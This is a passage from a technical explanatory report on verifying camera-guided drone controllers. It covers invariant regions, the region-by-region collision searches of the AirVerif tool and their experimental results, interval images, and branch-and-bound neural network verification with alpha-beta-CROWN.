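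### How the regions depend on the renderer

Invariant regions would still exist and have flat faces with an ordinary renderer, which does not move corners to the pixel grid. The faces would be flat because the camera positions from which a triangle's side passes exactly over a given pixel's centre lie in a plane. This plane contains the side and is parallel to the line of sight through that pixel.

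Without the grid rule, though, there would be far more of these planes. A side can cross any of 2,401 pixel centres on the drone's canvas, whereas under the rule a vertex can cross only about 100 lines, the boundaries of the rows and columns. In the triangle example, the slanted side from (−1, 6, 180) to (2, 1, 180) passes through more than 30 rows of pixels. When the camera moves sideways by 21 centimetres, one pixel's width at that distance, the side crosses about one centre in each of those rows, so the image would change roughly every seven millimetres. The starting cube that fitted inside one region would probably span several.

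Many renderers also correct colours for perspective by adjusting the corner weights for depth, because the middle of a receding wall in the picture is not the middle of the real wall. With this correction, the colours of a multicoloured wall shift slightly as the camera moves forward, even if every corner stays in its pixel. Depths calculated this way also no longer change by equal amounts, so the proof for fully visible triangles would need another argument.

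The grid rule could also use a finer grid, as graphics hardware does when it rounds corners to 1/256 of a pixel. The theorem's reasoning about corners would still work, but the regions would be tiny. A corner ten metres ahead would stay in the same grid cell only for camera positions within an area of about 0.57 by 0.43 millimetres, so that corner alone would divide a one-centimetre cube of positions into about 450 pieces.

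The approach fails for renderers that blend colours smoothly. If a pixel on the edge of a trunk mixes brown and green according to how much of it the trunk covers, almost any camera movement changes the mixture, and the image stays the same only if rounding the colours removes the change. Scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are coloured, partly transparent blobs fitted to photographs, have the same property. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates limits on all the images from a range of camera positions instead of looking for positions that give identical images.

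### How many regions a cube contains

Mitra and colleagues note that the number of invariant regions can be huge and is at most the number of different images the canvas can show. For the drone's camera, that limit is 256 to the power of 7,203, a number with more than 17,000 digits. The limit guarantees that the number of different images is finite, but it has no practical use. The formula can also produce more regions than there are images, because overly strict conditions, such as those on hidden vertices, may separate positions that share an image.

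A rough estimate for a one-centimetre cube is more helpful. Suppose all the vertices are ten metres ahead, at unrelated positions. For each vertex, the planes where it changes column are 14.6 centimetres apart, so the chance that one of them passes through the cube is about 1 in 15. For rows the chance is about 1 in 11. On average, *n* vertices therefore make 0.068*n* cuts in one direction and 0.092*n* in the other, and these divide the cube into roughly

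(1 + 0.068*n*)(1 + 0.092*n*)

regions. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, the two averages rise to 2.7 and 2.0 cuts per vertex.

| Visible vertices | Regions, drone's camera | Regions, 1920 × 1080 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10 | 3 | 590 |
| 100 | 80 | 55,000 |
| 1,000 | 6,400 | 5.4 million |

For large numbers of vertices, doubling the number roughly quadruples the number of regions. Real scenes will have more or fewer regions than this estimate. The corners of a house share coordinates, so several of them may change column at the same moment and make only one cut. But nearby vertices make many more cuts than distant ones, and cut points at the edge of the view add further cuts. The estimate also ignores the slight tilt of the planes, which lets some of them cross inside the cube and create extra pieces. In general, *m* planes can divide space into at most 1 + *m* + *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + *m*(*m*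 − 1)(*m* − 2)/6 parts, which is 697 for the 16 cuts expected from 100 vertices. The true number should be much closer to 80, because the column planes are all nearly parallel inside such a small cube, and so are the row planes.

The table shows why low resolution helps so much. A 49 by 49 pixel image is very crude, but it makes the regions large enough to count. With a full high-definition image, even a scene with ten visible vertices would require hundreds of regions per cubic centimetre.

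### Splitting a region completely

The estimate does not tell the verifier where the regions are. Habeeb and colleagues find them with a constraint solver, in a loop that works for any convex polyhedron *R* of camera positions:

1. Ask the solver for a point *p* in *R* that lies outside all the regions found so far.
2. Compute the image at *p* and the inequalities of the invariant region around *p*.
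3. Store the image together with the part of that region inside *R*.
4. Add the condition that any new point must lie outside this region, and return to step 1.

The loop stops when the solver proves that no such point exists. The stored regions then cover all of *R*, and the list of images is complete.

If the starting cube in the triangle example is moved up two centimetres, *y*′ runs from 4.47 to 4.48. The boundary at about 4.473, where the lowest vertex changes row, then passes through the cube. The solver might first return a point with *y*′ = 4.471, whose region covers the lower part of the cube, including the boundary. Once this region is excluded, the next point must lie higher up, perhaps at 4.478, and its region covers the rest of the cube. On the third request no point satisfies all the conditions, so the loop ends with two images and two regions.

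Each pair of inequalities has one "≤" and one "<", so a point exactly on the boundary between two pixels belongs to only one region, and the regions neither overlap nor leave gaps. The Parma Polyhedra Library can represent both kinds of inequality with fractions as coefficients, which avoids rounding that could open a thin gap between two regions.

The loop always ends if the solver answers every request. Each region corresponds to one combination of pixels for the vertices and cut points, together with a list of what is in view. There are finitely many such combinations, and none can occur twice.

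In practice the solver may take too long to return a result. A point lies outside a region if any one of the region's inequalities fails, so each excluded region adds a condition with many alternatives. The solver may have to try combinations of these alternatives across all the regions found so far. In their 2023 experiments, Habeeb and colleagues limited each call to three minutes. In a scene with 786 edges, the solver ran out of time before it had listed all the images the camera could record from within a one-centimetre cube, and their tool, AirVerif, continued with an incomplete list. Any collision AirVerif then finds is real, because the stored regions are correct, but it cannot conclude that the scene is safe without the missing regions.

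The researchers dealt with this by dividing the starting cube and running the tool again on the smaller pieces. Dividing the cube does not reduce the total number of regions, but the solver has fewer excluded regions to handle in each piece. For the scene with 786 edges, the approach worked on a piece measuring 0.5 by 0.5 by 1 centimetre, a quarter of the cube.

The loop was too slow for larger scenes. In a scene with 5,187 edges, AirVerif took more than nine hours to find 22 regions of a one-centimetre cube, or about 25 minutes per region, and had still not found them all. At that rate, finding a thousand regions would take more than two weeks, and a verifier has to repeat the decomposition each time the drone moves and takes a new image.

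## Searching every trajectory region by region

Invariant regions reduce infinitely many flights to a finite number of cases, because the controller gives the same command at every position in a region. In 2023 Habeeb and colleagues published three procedures that search these cases. CheckSafety follows every region separately. AbstractCheckSafety joins regions that receive the same command, and FindCollisions finds as many collisions as it can.

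### Following each piece to the target

CheckSafety applies the following steps to a region *R*, which at first is the initial region:

1. Split *R* into invariant pieces and keep the image that belongs to each.
2. Run the network on the image of one piece and look up the velocity *u* for its command.
3. Shift the piece by *τ*·*u*. The result is the post region, the set of positions where the drone takes its next image.
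4. Form the convex hull of the piece and its post region, which is the smallest convex solid that contains both. This is the swept volume.
5. Test the swept volume against every triangle in the scene. If it touches one, return "unsafe".
6. Remove the part of the post region that has reached the target.
7. If anything remains, apply all the steps to it. Then return to step 2 with the next piece of *R*.

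When no pieces are left, CheckSafety returns "safe".

The search is depth-first, so it follows one piece all the way to the target before starting the next. In the experiments, it queried the solver for one position and followed the piece around that position to the end before querying for another, instead of completing the list in step 1 first.

In step 5, the constraint solver looks for a point that lies in both the triangle and the swept volume. Each test is simple, but the verifier repeats it for every piece and every triangle.

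A contact in step 5 is always a real collision if the piece is convex, because the hull then contains only positions that some flight passes through. To see this, write *v* for the shift. Every point of the hull has the form (1 − *s*)·*a* + *s*·(*b* + *v*), where *a* and *b* are positions in the piece and *s* lies between 0 and 1. Rearranged, this is

((1 − *s*)·*a* + *s*·*b*) + *s*·*v*

The part in brackets is a position in the piece, because the piece is convex. A drone that starts the cycle there reaches the point after a fraction *s* of the sampling period. If an invariant region is not convex, the verifier has to cut it into convex parts first. Otherwise the hull fills in the region's concave parts and may touch a triangle that no flight touches.

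Step 7 of the published pseudocode mistakenly discards the result of searching the next region, so the algorithm, if followed literally, could return "safe" after finding a collision in the second cycle. The correctness proof makes sense only if an "unsafe" result ends the whole search.

### Why the search ends with the right verdict

Habeeb and colleagues base their termination proof on a game by the logician Raymond Smullyan. A box holds balls numbered with positive whole numbers. In each move, the player takes out one ball and may put in any finite number of balls with lower numbers. A ball numbered 1 cannot be replaced. The box is empty after finitely many moves, whatever the player chooses.

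In CheckSafety, the balls are the regions still waiting to be searched, and a region's number is the distance from the target plane to its farthest point. The search replaces a region with finitely many successors, all closer to the target. Distances are not whole numbers, though, so they could decrease forever, as in the sequence 1, ½, ¼, and so on. The assumption of minimum progress rules this out. If the drone advances by at least *c*·*τ* in every cycle, dividing the distance by *c*·*τ* and rounding up gives a whole number that falls by at least one each time.

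Unlike CheckSafety, the 2018 lidar method of Sun, Khedr and Shoukry lacks this guarantee. Habeeb and colleagues point out that it may keep refining its regions without ever finishing.

Suppose some flight from the initial region hits a tree in its fifth cycle. The flight starts in one of the first pieces, because together they cover the whole region. That piece moves by the same command as the flight, so the flight's next position lies in the post region and therefore in one of that region's pieces. The same reasoning applies to the third, fourth and fifth positions. When the search reaches the fifth piece in this chain, the swept volume contains the point of impact, so CheckSafety cannot return "safe".

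The verdict "unsafe" is just as reliable. CheckSafety only cuts and shifts regions, without adding positions, so each position the search considers lies on a real flight. An engineer can also easily recover the starting point of a colliding flight and replay the flight in a simulator. If the drone flew right, straight and straight before the cycle in which it crashed, subtracting those three shifts from its last position before the crash gives the starting point.

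CheckSafety is therefore sound and complete for the model if the solver returns an answer to every request and the invariant regions are correct. The gap in the proof for clipped triangles affects the second condition.

### How the number of regions grows

Each region moves to a new place, where new pixel boundaries cut it again. If one column boundary and one row boundary cross every region, each region becomes four, so twelve images would produce 4¹² regions, or almost 17 million. Habeeb and colleagues describe the number of regions as growing exponentially with the number of steps.

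That is a worst case, because the pieces become smaller and many boundaries miss them. For the modelled drone, the number of pieces must eventually grow more slowly than exponentially. The drone's three moves are fixed shifts, so "left" then "right" leads to the same place as "right" then "left". The 265,720 possible sequences of up to eleven commands therefore lead to only 364 different places relative to the start. The pixel boundaries at each place cut the cube only once, however many sequences lead there. With one column boundary and one row boundary per place, there can be roughly 365 × 365 pieces, or about 133,000.

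This is still far too many for a solver that may need minutes to find a single region, and the number grows with the detail of the scene. For the 100 visible vertices of the earlier estimate, which gave about 80 regions in a cube, the same calculation allows about eight million pieces after twelve images. The argument also fails for a vehicle that turns its body as it steers, because the order of its commands then affects where it ends up.

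### Joining pieces with the same command

Much of this work is unnecessary. Two pieces separated by a pixel boundary in the first cycle stay separate for the rest of the search, even if the network gives both the same command every time. In that case, CheckSafety moves the two neighbouring pieces along the same path and tests each against every triangle.

AbstractCheckSafety removes such old cuts. It splits a region into invariant pieces as before, then groups the pieces by command, which gives at most three groups for the drone. It forms the convex hull of each group, moves the hull as one region, tests its swept volume, removes the part in the target and splits the rest again. A region now has at most three successors instead of dozens.

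The hull over-approximates the group of pieces that share a command. These pieces need not be neighbours, and even neighbouring pieces can form a non-convex shape, so the hull can include positions outside the group. At some of these positions the drone actually flies in another direction, and in later cycles there may be some that it never reaches. A contact between the hull's swept volume and a triangle can therefore be a spurious collision.

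When a contact occurs, the verifier tests each piece of the group separately. If a piece's own swept volume touches the triangle, the verifier isolates the part that leads to the contact. A function called CheckReach then traces this part backwards. It subtracts the shift to undo the last move and checks whether the result overlaps any actual piece of the previous group. If it does, CheckReach keeps the overlap and goes back another cycle. The collision is real if the trace reaches a piece of the initial region. If every branch ends earlier, the collision is spurious and the search continues.

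### A suspected collision, traced back over two steps

Suppose that the front face of the starting cube is a square of 10 by 10 millimetres, and measure positions in millimetres from its lower left corner. One column boundary and one row boundary divide the cube into four pieces:

| Piece | Across | Up | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | right |
| Lower right | 5 to 10 | 0 to 5 | right |
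| Upper left | 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 | right |
| Upper right | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | straight |

If the drone flies one metre per cycle, the command "right" moves it 500 millimetres to the right and 866 forward. The three pieces with this command form an L. Their convex hull also covers half of the upper right piece, up to the diagonal where the two coordinates add up to 15. The verifier moves this hull 500 millimetres to the right and finds no obstacle on the way. It treats the upper right piece as a separate group.

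At the new place, a row boundary at a height of 6 divides the hull into a lower and an upper piece. The network outputs "straight" for both, so they form one group, which moves a metre forward. This time a leaf is in the way. It is a triangle with one corner at 507 across and 7 up, and the rest of it lies further up and to the right. The corner is inside the swept volume, because 7 + 7 is less than 15.

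Only the upper of the two pieces touches the leaf, at positions between 507 and 508 across and between 7 and 8 up. Subtracting the earlier shift of 500 across gives starting positions between 7 and 8 in both directions. None of the three "right" pieces contains such a position, because the two lower pieces end at a height of 5 and the upper left piece ends at 5 across. The collision is therefore spurious. A drone that starts at (7, 7), for example, flies straight ahead in its first cycle and never comes near this leaf.

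If the leaf hung lower, with its corner at 509 across and 4 up, the trace would lead back to (9, 4). This position lies in the lower right piece, so the collision would be real and AbstractCheckSafety would return "unsafe".

CheckSafety would not have flagged the first leaf as suspect, because it does not consider any drone at (507, 7). But it would have tracked the three "right" pieces separately, and the boundary at height 6 would have cut one of them again, leaving four pieces instead of two. With a few hundred vertices in view and a dozen cycles, the difference in the number of pieces is much larger.

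### Are the verdicts of the grouped search still exact?

Habeeb and colleagues prove that CheckReach reports a collision exactly when a real flight can collide. Every real flight stays inside the chain of hulls, so a real collision always produces a contact, which CheckReach confirms. Conversely, CheckReach accepts a collision only if it finds a real piece at every step back to the start. The image in each piece produces the command used at that step, so a flight can follow the traced path forwards. The search ends because every hull is closer to the target than the one it came from.

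This pseudocode also contains a slip. To isolate the positions that lead to a contact, it keeps those whose next position lies on the triangle. But a drone that flies through a leaf in the middle of a cycle is already behind the leaf when the cycle ends. Taken literally, the rule would dismiss this crash as spurious and could lead to a false "safe" result. The condition has to cover the drone's whole movement during the cycle.

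The grouped search gives exact verdicts, but it can still be slow. The hull adds positions, and the verifier has to find all of their images in the next cycle. The number of groups can triple at every step if the network keeps giving all three commands. Tracing can also branch, since a suspicious part may overlap several pieces of the previous group. The method saves time when most neighbouring positions receive the same command, as they probably do on an ordinary stretch of road.

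### Looking for collisions first

A single collision is enough for the verdict "unsafe", but an engineer who wants to retrain the network needs more examples, preferably from different places. FindCollisions, a version of CheckSafety, collects these examples. It examines the most suspicious pieces first, records each collision it finds, and continues searching.

The ranking treats obstacles somewhat like magnets. For a position *p*, the procedure takes the distances *d*₁, *d*₂, … to the nearby triangles between the initial region and the target, and adds up their reciprocals:

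1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + …

This sum grows as the drone approaches an obstacle. Its gradient, the direction in which it grows fastest, therefore points towards the obstacles. The pull of each obstacle is proportional to 1/*d*², so a tree at half the distance counts four times as much. The priority of a piece is

cos *θ* = (*u* · *g*) / (|*u*| |*g*|)

where *g* is the gradient at some point of the piece, *u* is the velocity for the network's command, and *θ* is the angle between them. The value is 1 if the drone flies straight at the obstacles and −1 if it flies directly away. If the only nearby tree stands 30 degrees to the right at the drone's height, a piece with the command "right" gets 1, a piece with "straight" gets 0.87 and a piece with "left" gets 0.5.

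Within a one-centimetre cube, this ranking mostly just orders the three commands. Moving the drone by a centimetre changes the direction to a tree five metres away by only about 0.1 degrees, so all pieces with the same command have almost the same priority. The ranking can direct the search towards the tree, but it hardly distinguishes a piece that grazes the trunk from one that just misses it.

Ranking also adds a delay, because FindCollisions has to find all the pieces of a region before it can sort them, whereas CheckSafety can follow the first piece as soon as the solver returns it.

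### The tool AirVerif

Habeeb and colleagues implemented the three procedures in AirVerif, whose name alludes to the drone simulator AirSim. The input comes from Blender, which exports the coordinates of the scene's triangles. From there the data for the grouped search pass through a loop of modules:

- Z3 and the Parma Polyhedra Library split the current region into invariant regions.
- A renderer computes one image for each invariant region, and the neural network turns the image into a command.
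- The tool groups the regions by command. The polyhedra library forms their hulls, post regions and swept volumes.
- Z3 tests the swept volumes for collisions.
- The last module removes what has reached the target and sends the rest back to the start of the loop.

The first module is the weak point because Z3 may time out before finding all the regions. AirVerif then continues with an incomplete list. It can still report a collision, because CheckReach traces the contact back through regions the tool has computed, but it cannot return "safe" without restarting on smaller parts of the cube.

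### What AirVerif could decide

The 2023 experiments ran on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7 processor and 64 gigabytes of memory. Habeeb and colleagues tested CheckSafety and AbstractCheckSafety on 18 cases, each pairing a scene with a starting region. The road scenes had between 36 and 786 edges. All but one of the starting regions were the usual one-centimetre cubes, 9.5 metres from the target. Only CheckSafety had a time limit, which was 30 minutes per case.

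Eleven of the cases were safe. Where CheckSafety timed out, the table gives the number of paths (chains of regions from start to target) that it had found safe by then.

| Edges | CheckSafety | AbstractCheckSafety |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | safe, 54 s | safe, 2 min 58 s |
| 39 | safe, 3 min 42 s | safe, 3 min 15 s |
| 66 | undecided, 86 paths | safe, 4 min |
| 100 | undecided, 24 paths | safe, 3 min 45 s |
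| 100 | undecided, 30 paths | safe, 5 min 9 s |
| 186 | undecided, 47 paths | safe, 18 min 16 s |
| 310 | undecided, 42 paths | safe, 16 min |
| 313 | undecided, 38 paths | safe, 40 min 9 s |
| 336 | undecided, 53 paths | safe, 17 min 18 s |
| 636 | undecided, 15 paths | safe, 27 min 38 s |
| 786 | undecided, 9 paths | safe, 16 min |

The exact search proved safety in only two scenes, both with at most 39 edges. It took about 21 seconds per path in the scene with 66 edges and about 200 seconds per path in the scene with 786. Verifying only some paths is still somewhat useful, because flights along them are certainly safe, but it leaves the scene safety problem unsolved.

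The last row of the table covers only a quarter of the starting cube because the solver timed out on the full cube. The 2023 results include no verdict for the other three quarters.

Scenes with more edges generally took longer, but the number of edges doesn't reliably predict the time for an individual scene. A scene with 313 edges took two and a half times as long as one with 310. The objects' positions probably matter a great deal, because near vertices divide a region much more finely than distant ones.

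In the remaining seven cases, both searches found a collision. Habeeb and colleagues also ran FindCollisions on each of these cases for 30 minutes. The next table compares how long each procedure took to find its first collision.

| Edges | CheckSafety | AbstractCheckSafety | FindCollisions | Collisions found by FindCollisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 13 s | 50 s | 291 s | 1 |
| 42 | 6 s | 32 s | 27 s | 4 |
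| 51 | 7 s | 50 s | 141 s | 6 |
| 57 | 4 s | 57 s | 88 s | 12 |
| 78 | 334 s | 63 s | 55 s | 7 |
| 171 | 190 s | 170 s | 273 s | 3 |
| 786 | 69 s | over 2,720 s | 709 s | 3 |

Altogether, CheckSafety decided nine of the 18 cases and AbstractCheckSafety decided all of them. AbstractCheckSafety had no time limit, which accounts for a small part of this difference. Two of its runs took longer than 30 minutes, so under CheckSafety's 30-minute limit it would have decided 16 cases.

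CheckSafety was the fastest of the three in five of the seven unsafe cases, because the first path it followed led to a collision. It had to follow 16 paths in the scene with 78 edges and 12 in the scene with 171 edges, and the grouped search was faster in both. For a new scene, it would make sense to run both at once, because CheckSafety may find a collision within seconds, and if it doesn't, the grouped search has a better chance of proving safety.

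### Did ranking the regions help?

FindCollisions found a collision on the first path it followed in every scene. Habeeb and colleagues take this as a sign that ranking works well with invariant regions. But the evidence for the ranking is weak, because CheckSafety has no ranking and also succeeded on its first path in five of the seven scenes. The ranking could have reduced the number of paths only in the other two. It saved almost five minutes in one, but in the other FindCollisions took 83 seconds longer than CheckSafety because it had to list all the pieces first.

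The benefit of working with regions is clearer. These are the seven cases in which simulated flights, ranked in the same way, found no collision. Simulations can miss a collision even when the first region that a search follows is unsafe, because a region counts as colliding if any part of it, however small, touches a triangle. If one starting position in 10,000 leads to a crash, a thousand random flights have about a 90 percent chance of missing every crash.

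Where crashes are common, FindCollisions loses this advantage but still spends time computing regions. In the two scenes where simulation did better, FindCollisions took 357 and 97 seconds to find its first collision, while simulation took one second. After half an hour, simulation had found 23 collisions to FindCollisions' 8 in the first scene, and 15 to 3 in the second.

These totals count slightly different things. Each of the 23 simulated collisions is one flight, and several of those flights may have started in the same invariant region and hit the same tree in the same way. FindCollisions counts regions, each of which can represent infinitely many flights. It may also count the same region more than once, because the procedure as printed keeps moving a region after it has touched a triangle, and the region may then hit a second obstacle. For retraining a network, the number of different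 situations would be more informative than either total.

More recent verifiers combine the two kinds of search. Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting region into cells, simulate a dense sample of flights from each cell, and also calculate where whole sets of positions can go. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to decide which cells to verify first and where to split them. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe starts, it is neither wholly safe nor wholly unsafe, so the method splits it along the boundary that the simulations suggest. If a cell seems safe but the calculated limits are too loose to prove it, the method splits it in the direction that most changes the controller's actions. In a standard test of balancing a pole on a cart, this left 8.18 percent of the starting region undecided,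 compared with 21.88 percent when cells were halved in every direction. Both groups replace the camera with a learned image generator, so their proofs apply to the generator's images and not to a 3D scene.

### What still limits the grouped search

Joining pieces leaves the verifier fewer regions to move, but finding the pieces takes just as much work, because AbstractCheckSafety needs every image from a region, and the command for each, before it can form any group. Mitra and colleagues, whose survey shares an author with AirVerif, give a running time of about an hour for the largest scenes and call scalability a remaining challenge.

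Most of those images do not matter individually. If the network outputs "straight" for all 80 images from a region, that one fact is enough for verification, but the verifier has to compute 80 invariant regions to establish it. Habeeb and colleagues therefore suggested at the end of the 2023 paper that a verifier could instead determine the network's possible commands from interval images.

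## Bounding all the images from a region and the network's response

An interval image gives each pixel a range of values for red, green and blue. It represents every image whose colour values all lie within these ranges. An interval image for the drone's camera has 7,203 ranges. If a pixel shows the same grey road from everywhere in the region, each of its ranges is a single value. If the edge of a trunk can cross the pixel, its ranges extend from the colour of the trunk to the colour of whatever is behind it.

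An interval image for a region only has to include every image the camera can record there, though it may include others. The verifier therefore does not have to count the recordable images or find where one changes into the next. If the network never outputs "left" for any image in this larger set, the drone never turns left in the region.

### Computing the ranges

Listing all the images and taking the lowest and highest value at each pixel would give the tightest ranges, but AirVerif often could not complete the list. Habeeb and colleagues avoid listing the images by first treating each triangle as if alone in the scene. By the earlier estimate, 1,000 visible vertices divide a one-centimetre cube into about 6,400 invariant regions, but the three vertices of a single triangle divide it into only 1.5 on average. A scene with 2,000 triangles would therefore need about 3,000 small calculations,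 and in each the constraint solver must exclude only a few regions.

For each triangle, the procedure has three steps:

1. Find the invariant regions for this triangle alone.
2. Draw the triangle once for each of these regions. At every pixel it covers, store its colour and a range of depths. At every other pixel, store the background colour and an infinite depth.
3. Merge the drawings by keeping the lowest and highest colour values and depths at each pixel.

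The depth in step 2 is a range because the camera can move forwards and backwards within the invariant region. The program first finds how near and how far each corner of the triangle can be. It then averages the three near limits using the pixel's usual corner weights, and does the same with the three far limits.

The program now combines the triangles, one pixel at a time:

4. Find the smallest far limit of any triangle at this pixel.
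5. Discard every triangle whose near limit is greater than that number.
6. Merge the colour ranges of the triangles that remain.

Step 5 removes surfaces that are certainly hidden. If a wall is at most 10.5 metres away at some pixel and a house is at least 20 metres away, the camera cannot see the house there from any position in the region. Without this step the ranges would still be sound, but they would include the house's colours at every pixel of the wall.

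As published, step 2 uses the colour of one vertex, so it is exact only for single-coloured triangles. Storing the range from the lowest to the highest value among the three vertices instead would make the step sound for other triangles, because that range includes every interpolated colour, even in clipped triangles.

In the scene with 5,187 edges, where AirVerif took more than nine hours on 22 regions, the new method computed the interval image for the whole starting cube in three minutes.

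### A red triangle in front of a green one

Habeeb and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a canvas of 10 by 10 pixels, a white background and two triangles, a red one about 10 units away and a green one about 20. Seen from the region, the red triangle alone produces four different images and the green one produces two.

Pixel (6, 3) is red in all four images of the red triangle. The green triangle covers this pixel in one of its two images and leaves it white in the other. Pixel (8, 3) is at the edge of both triangles. It is red in two of the four images and white in the other two, and it is green in one of the green triangle's images and white in the other. Merging gives these ranges:

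| Pixel | Source | Red | Green | Blue | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | red triangle | 255 | 0 | 0 | 10 to 10.5 |
| (6, 3) | green triangle | 0 to 255 | 255 | 0 to 255 | 20 to ∞ |
| (6, 3) | **interval image** | 255 | 0 | 0 | |
| (8, 3) | red triangle | 255 | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | 10 to ∞ |
| (8, 3) | green triangle | 0 to 255 | 255 | 0 to 255 | 20 to ∞ |
| (8, 3) | **interval image** | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | |

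At pixel (6, 3) the smallest far limit is 10.5. The green triangle's near limit is 20, so the program discards it and the pixel is certainly red. At pixel (8, 3) both far limits are infinite, because each triangle misses the pixel from some positions. Neither triangle is certain to hide the other, so the program merges their colours.

### Why no image is missing

For any camera position in the region and any pixel, suppose the nearest surface is a triangle *t* at depth *d*. The colour of *t* is in the range stored for *t*, because the program drew *t* once for every invariant region, including the one that contains this position. The depth *d* is also in the stored range, because each corner's depth lies between its near and far limits, so a weighted average of the three depths lies between the same weighted averages of the limits.

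Step 5 cannot have discarded *t*, because that would require another triangle whose far limit is smaller than the near limit of *t*. From the chosen position, this other triangle would be nearer than *d*, which contradicts the assumption that *t* is nearest. The final ranges therefore contain the colour of *t*. If no triangle covers the pixel from this position, every far limit is infinite, so the program discards nothing and the background colour is in the range.

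### What the ranges cannot express

In the example, pixel (8, 3) can only be red, green or white, but its three ranges allow all 16.8 million colours, including black and blue.

Treating pixels as independent causes a more serious loss. Suppose the vertical edge of a dark trunk stands against a bright sky, and *a* and *b* are the brightnesses of two pixels, one above the other, next to that edge, with 0 for trunk and 1 for sky. When the drone drifts far enough, the edge jumps to the next column and both pixels change together, so the camera records either (0, 0) or (1, 1). The interval image gives each pixel the range from 0 to 1, so it also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), in which the trunk has a notch, and every combination of greys. The difference *a* − *b* is 0 in every real image but can be anything from −1 to 1 in the interval image. This matters because many filters in image networks compute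 such differences to detect edges.

The depth test can also fail to discard hidden objects near the seams between triangles. A rectangular wall consists of two triangles that meet along a diagonal. A pixel near the diagonal may fall in one triangle from some camera positions and in the other from the rest. Although the two triangles together always cover the pixel, each misses it from some positions, so both have an infinite far limit. The program then can't discard a house behind the wall, and it includes colours from the house and the background that no camera would record at that pixel. Computing the ranges for the whole wall as one surface would prevent this.

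One way to measure the total loss is to count the commands that the interval images rule out. In the simplest road scene, the 12 regions had a total of 36 possible commands, and the interval images excluded 24, leaving one per region. Averaged over all scenes, they excluded 35.63 percent of commands. In the London scene, however, they excluded no commands in any of the 403 regions. This may be partly because the city is divided into many small triangles and so has many edges and seams.

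### Passing ranges through a network

The verifier must now determine which commands the network can output for the images in the set. It uses bound propagation, which computes limits on a function's outputs by passing limits on its inputs through each operation in turn.

Most of a network's operations are weighted sums, whose limits are easy to compute. The highest possible sum uses the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. The lowest possible sum uses the opposite limits. Many networks apply a function called ReLU between weighted sums, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0.

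A tiny network shows how this works and where it fails. Its inputs are the two pixels *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and it has two neurons:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*a* − *b*),  *h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

The score for "left" is *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the score for "straight" is always 1.2. Can any image in the set produce "left"?

Both *a* − *b* and *a* + *b* − 1 range from −1 to 1, so *h*₁ and *h*₂ each range from 0 to 1. The score for "left" is then at most 2, which doesn't show whether it can exceed 1.2. This bound is too loose because it treats the two neurons as independent, when in fact *h*₁ reaches 1 only if *b* is 0 and *h*₂ reaches 1 only if *b* is 1.

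Linear bounds keep track of this connection. Instead of a number, the verifier stores a formula in *a* and *b* that is never smaller than the neuron's output. For a neuron whose input *z* lies between −1 and 1, the straight line (*z* + 1)/2 lies on or above ReLU, touching it at both ends. This gives

*h*₁ ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2,  *h*₂ ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2

When the verifier adds the two formulas, *b* cancels and the score for "left" is at most *a* + 0.5, which cannot exceed 1.5. This bound is closer to the true maximum, but still above 1.2.

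In a deeper network, the verifier starts from the final scores and replaces each neuron with its bounding line, layer by layer, until only pixel values remain. If a neuron has a negative weight, an upper limit on the score requires a line below ReLU instead of above it. Any line *αz* with *α* between 0 and 1 works, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network.

### Splitting the problem into cases

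Each line is inexact only because the neuron's input could be positive or negative. If the input is always positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if it is always negative, ReLU outputs 0. Branch and bound therefore splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign, and computes new bounds for both. It then splits any case where the bounds are still inconclusive.

In the example, the verifier first splits on the sign of *a* − *b*:

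| Case | Limit on the score for "left" | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| *a* < *b* | (*a* + *b*)/2 | 1 |
| *a* ≥ *b* | *a* − *b* + (*a* + *b*)/2 | 1.5 |
| *a* ≥ *b* and *a* + *b* ≥ 1 | 2*a* − 1 | 1 |
| *a* ≥ *b* and *a* + *b* < 1 | *a* − *b* | 1 |

The verifier settles the case *a* < *b* immediately but has to split the case *a* ≥ *b* on the sign of *a* + *b* − 1. In both parts the limit is now 1, so no image in the set can produce "left".

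With *n* neurons of uncertain sign, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, and the method is practical only because good bounds settle most of them early. Some tools divide the input ranges instead of splitting on neuron signs, which works well for five inputs but would be a poor choice for thousands of pixels.

Habeeb and colleagues used alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a description of the tool by its developers. The "alpha" part tightens the bounds step by step, and the "beta" part adds the conditions that define each branch to the bound calculation. The tool runs many of these calculations in parallel on graphics processors. It handles convolutional layers and the step in the drone's network that keeps only the largest value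 in each block.

### One question for each command

For every interval image, the safety verifier queries alpha-beta-CROWN once per command. For "left", it checks whether any image in the set gives "left" a score at least as high as the scores for "straight" and "right". "Left" is ruled out if every image gives another command a higher score, even if that command differs between images. "Straight" may score highest on some images and "right" on others, so comparing "left" with only one of them can fail to rule it out where splitting into cases succeeds.

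If the answer is no for "left" and "right", the drone flies straight from everywhere in the region. If several commands remain possible, the safety verifier has to follow each of them. If alpha-beta-CROWN runs out of time, the safety verifier must count the command as possible, which is sound but adds work.

A "yes" does not prove that a real camera image can produce "left". Suppose the first neuron in the example had a weight of 1.5, so that the score for "left" was 1.5*h*₁ + *h*₂. For the image (1, 0) this score is 1.5, and "left" wins. A complete verifier would correctly answer that the set contains an image that produces "left". But the camera records only (0, 0) and (1, 1), with scores of 0 and 1, so the real drone never turns left here. More branch and bound cannot correct this, because the error is in the set of images. The remedy is refinement, which computes new interval images for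 smaller regions.

This use of network verifiers differs from the usual robustness check, which lets every pixel of one photograph change slightly, often by one or two shades out of 255. The network fails that check if any altered image changes its answer. Every altered image is a legitimate test, so treating the pixels as independent doesn't add images that the check should exclude.

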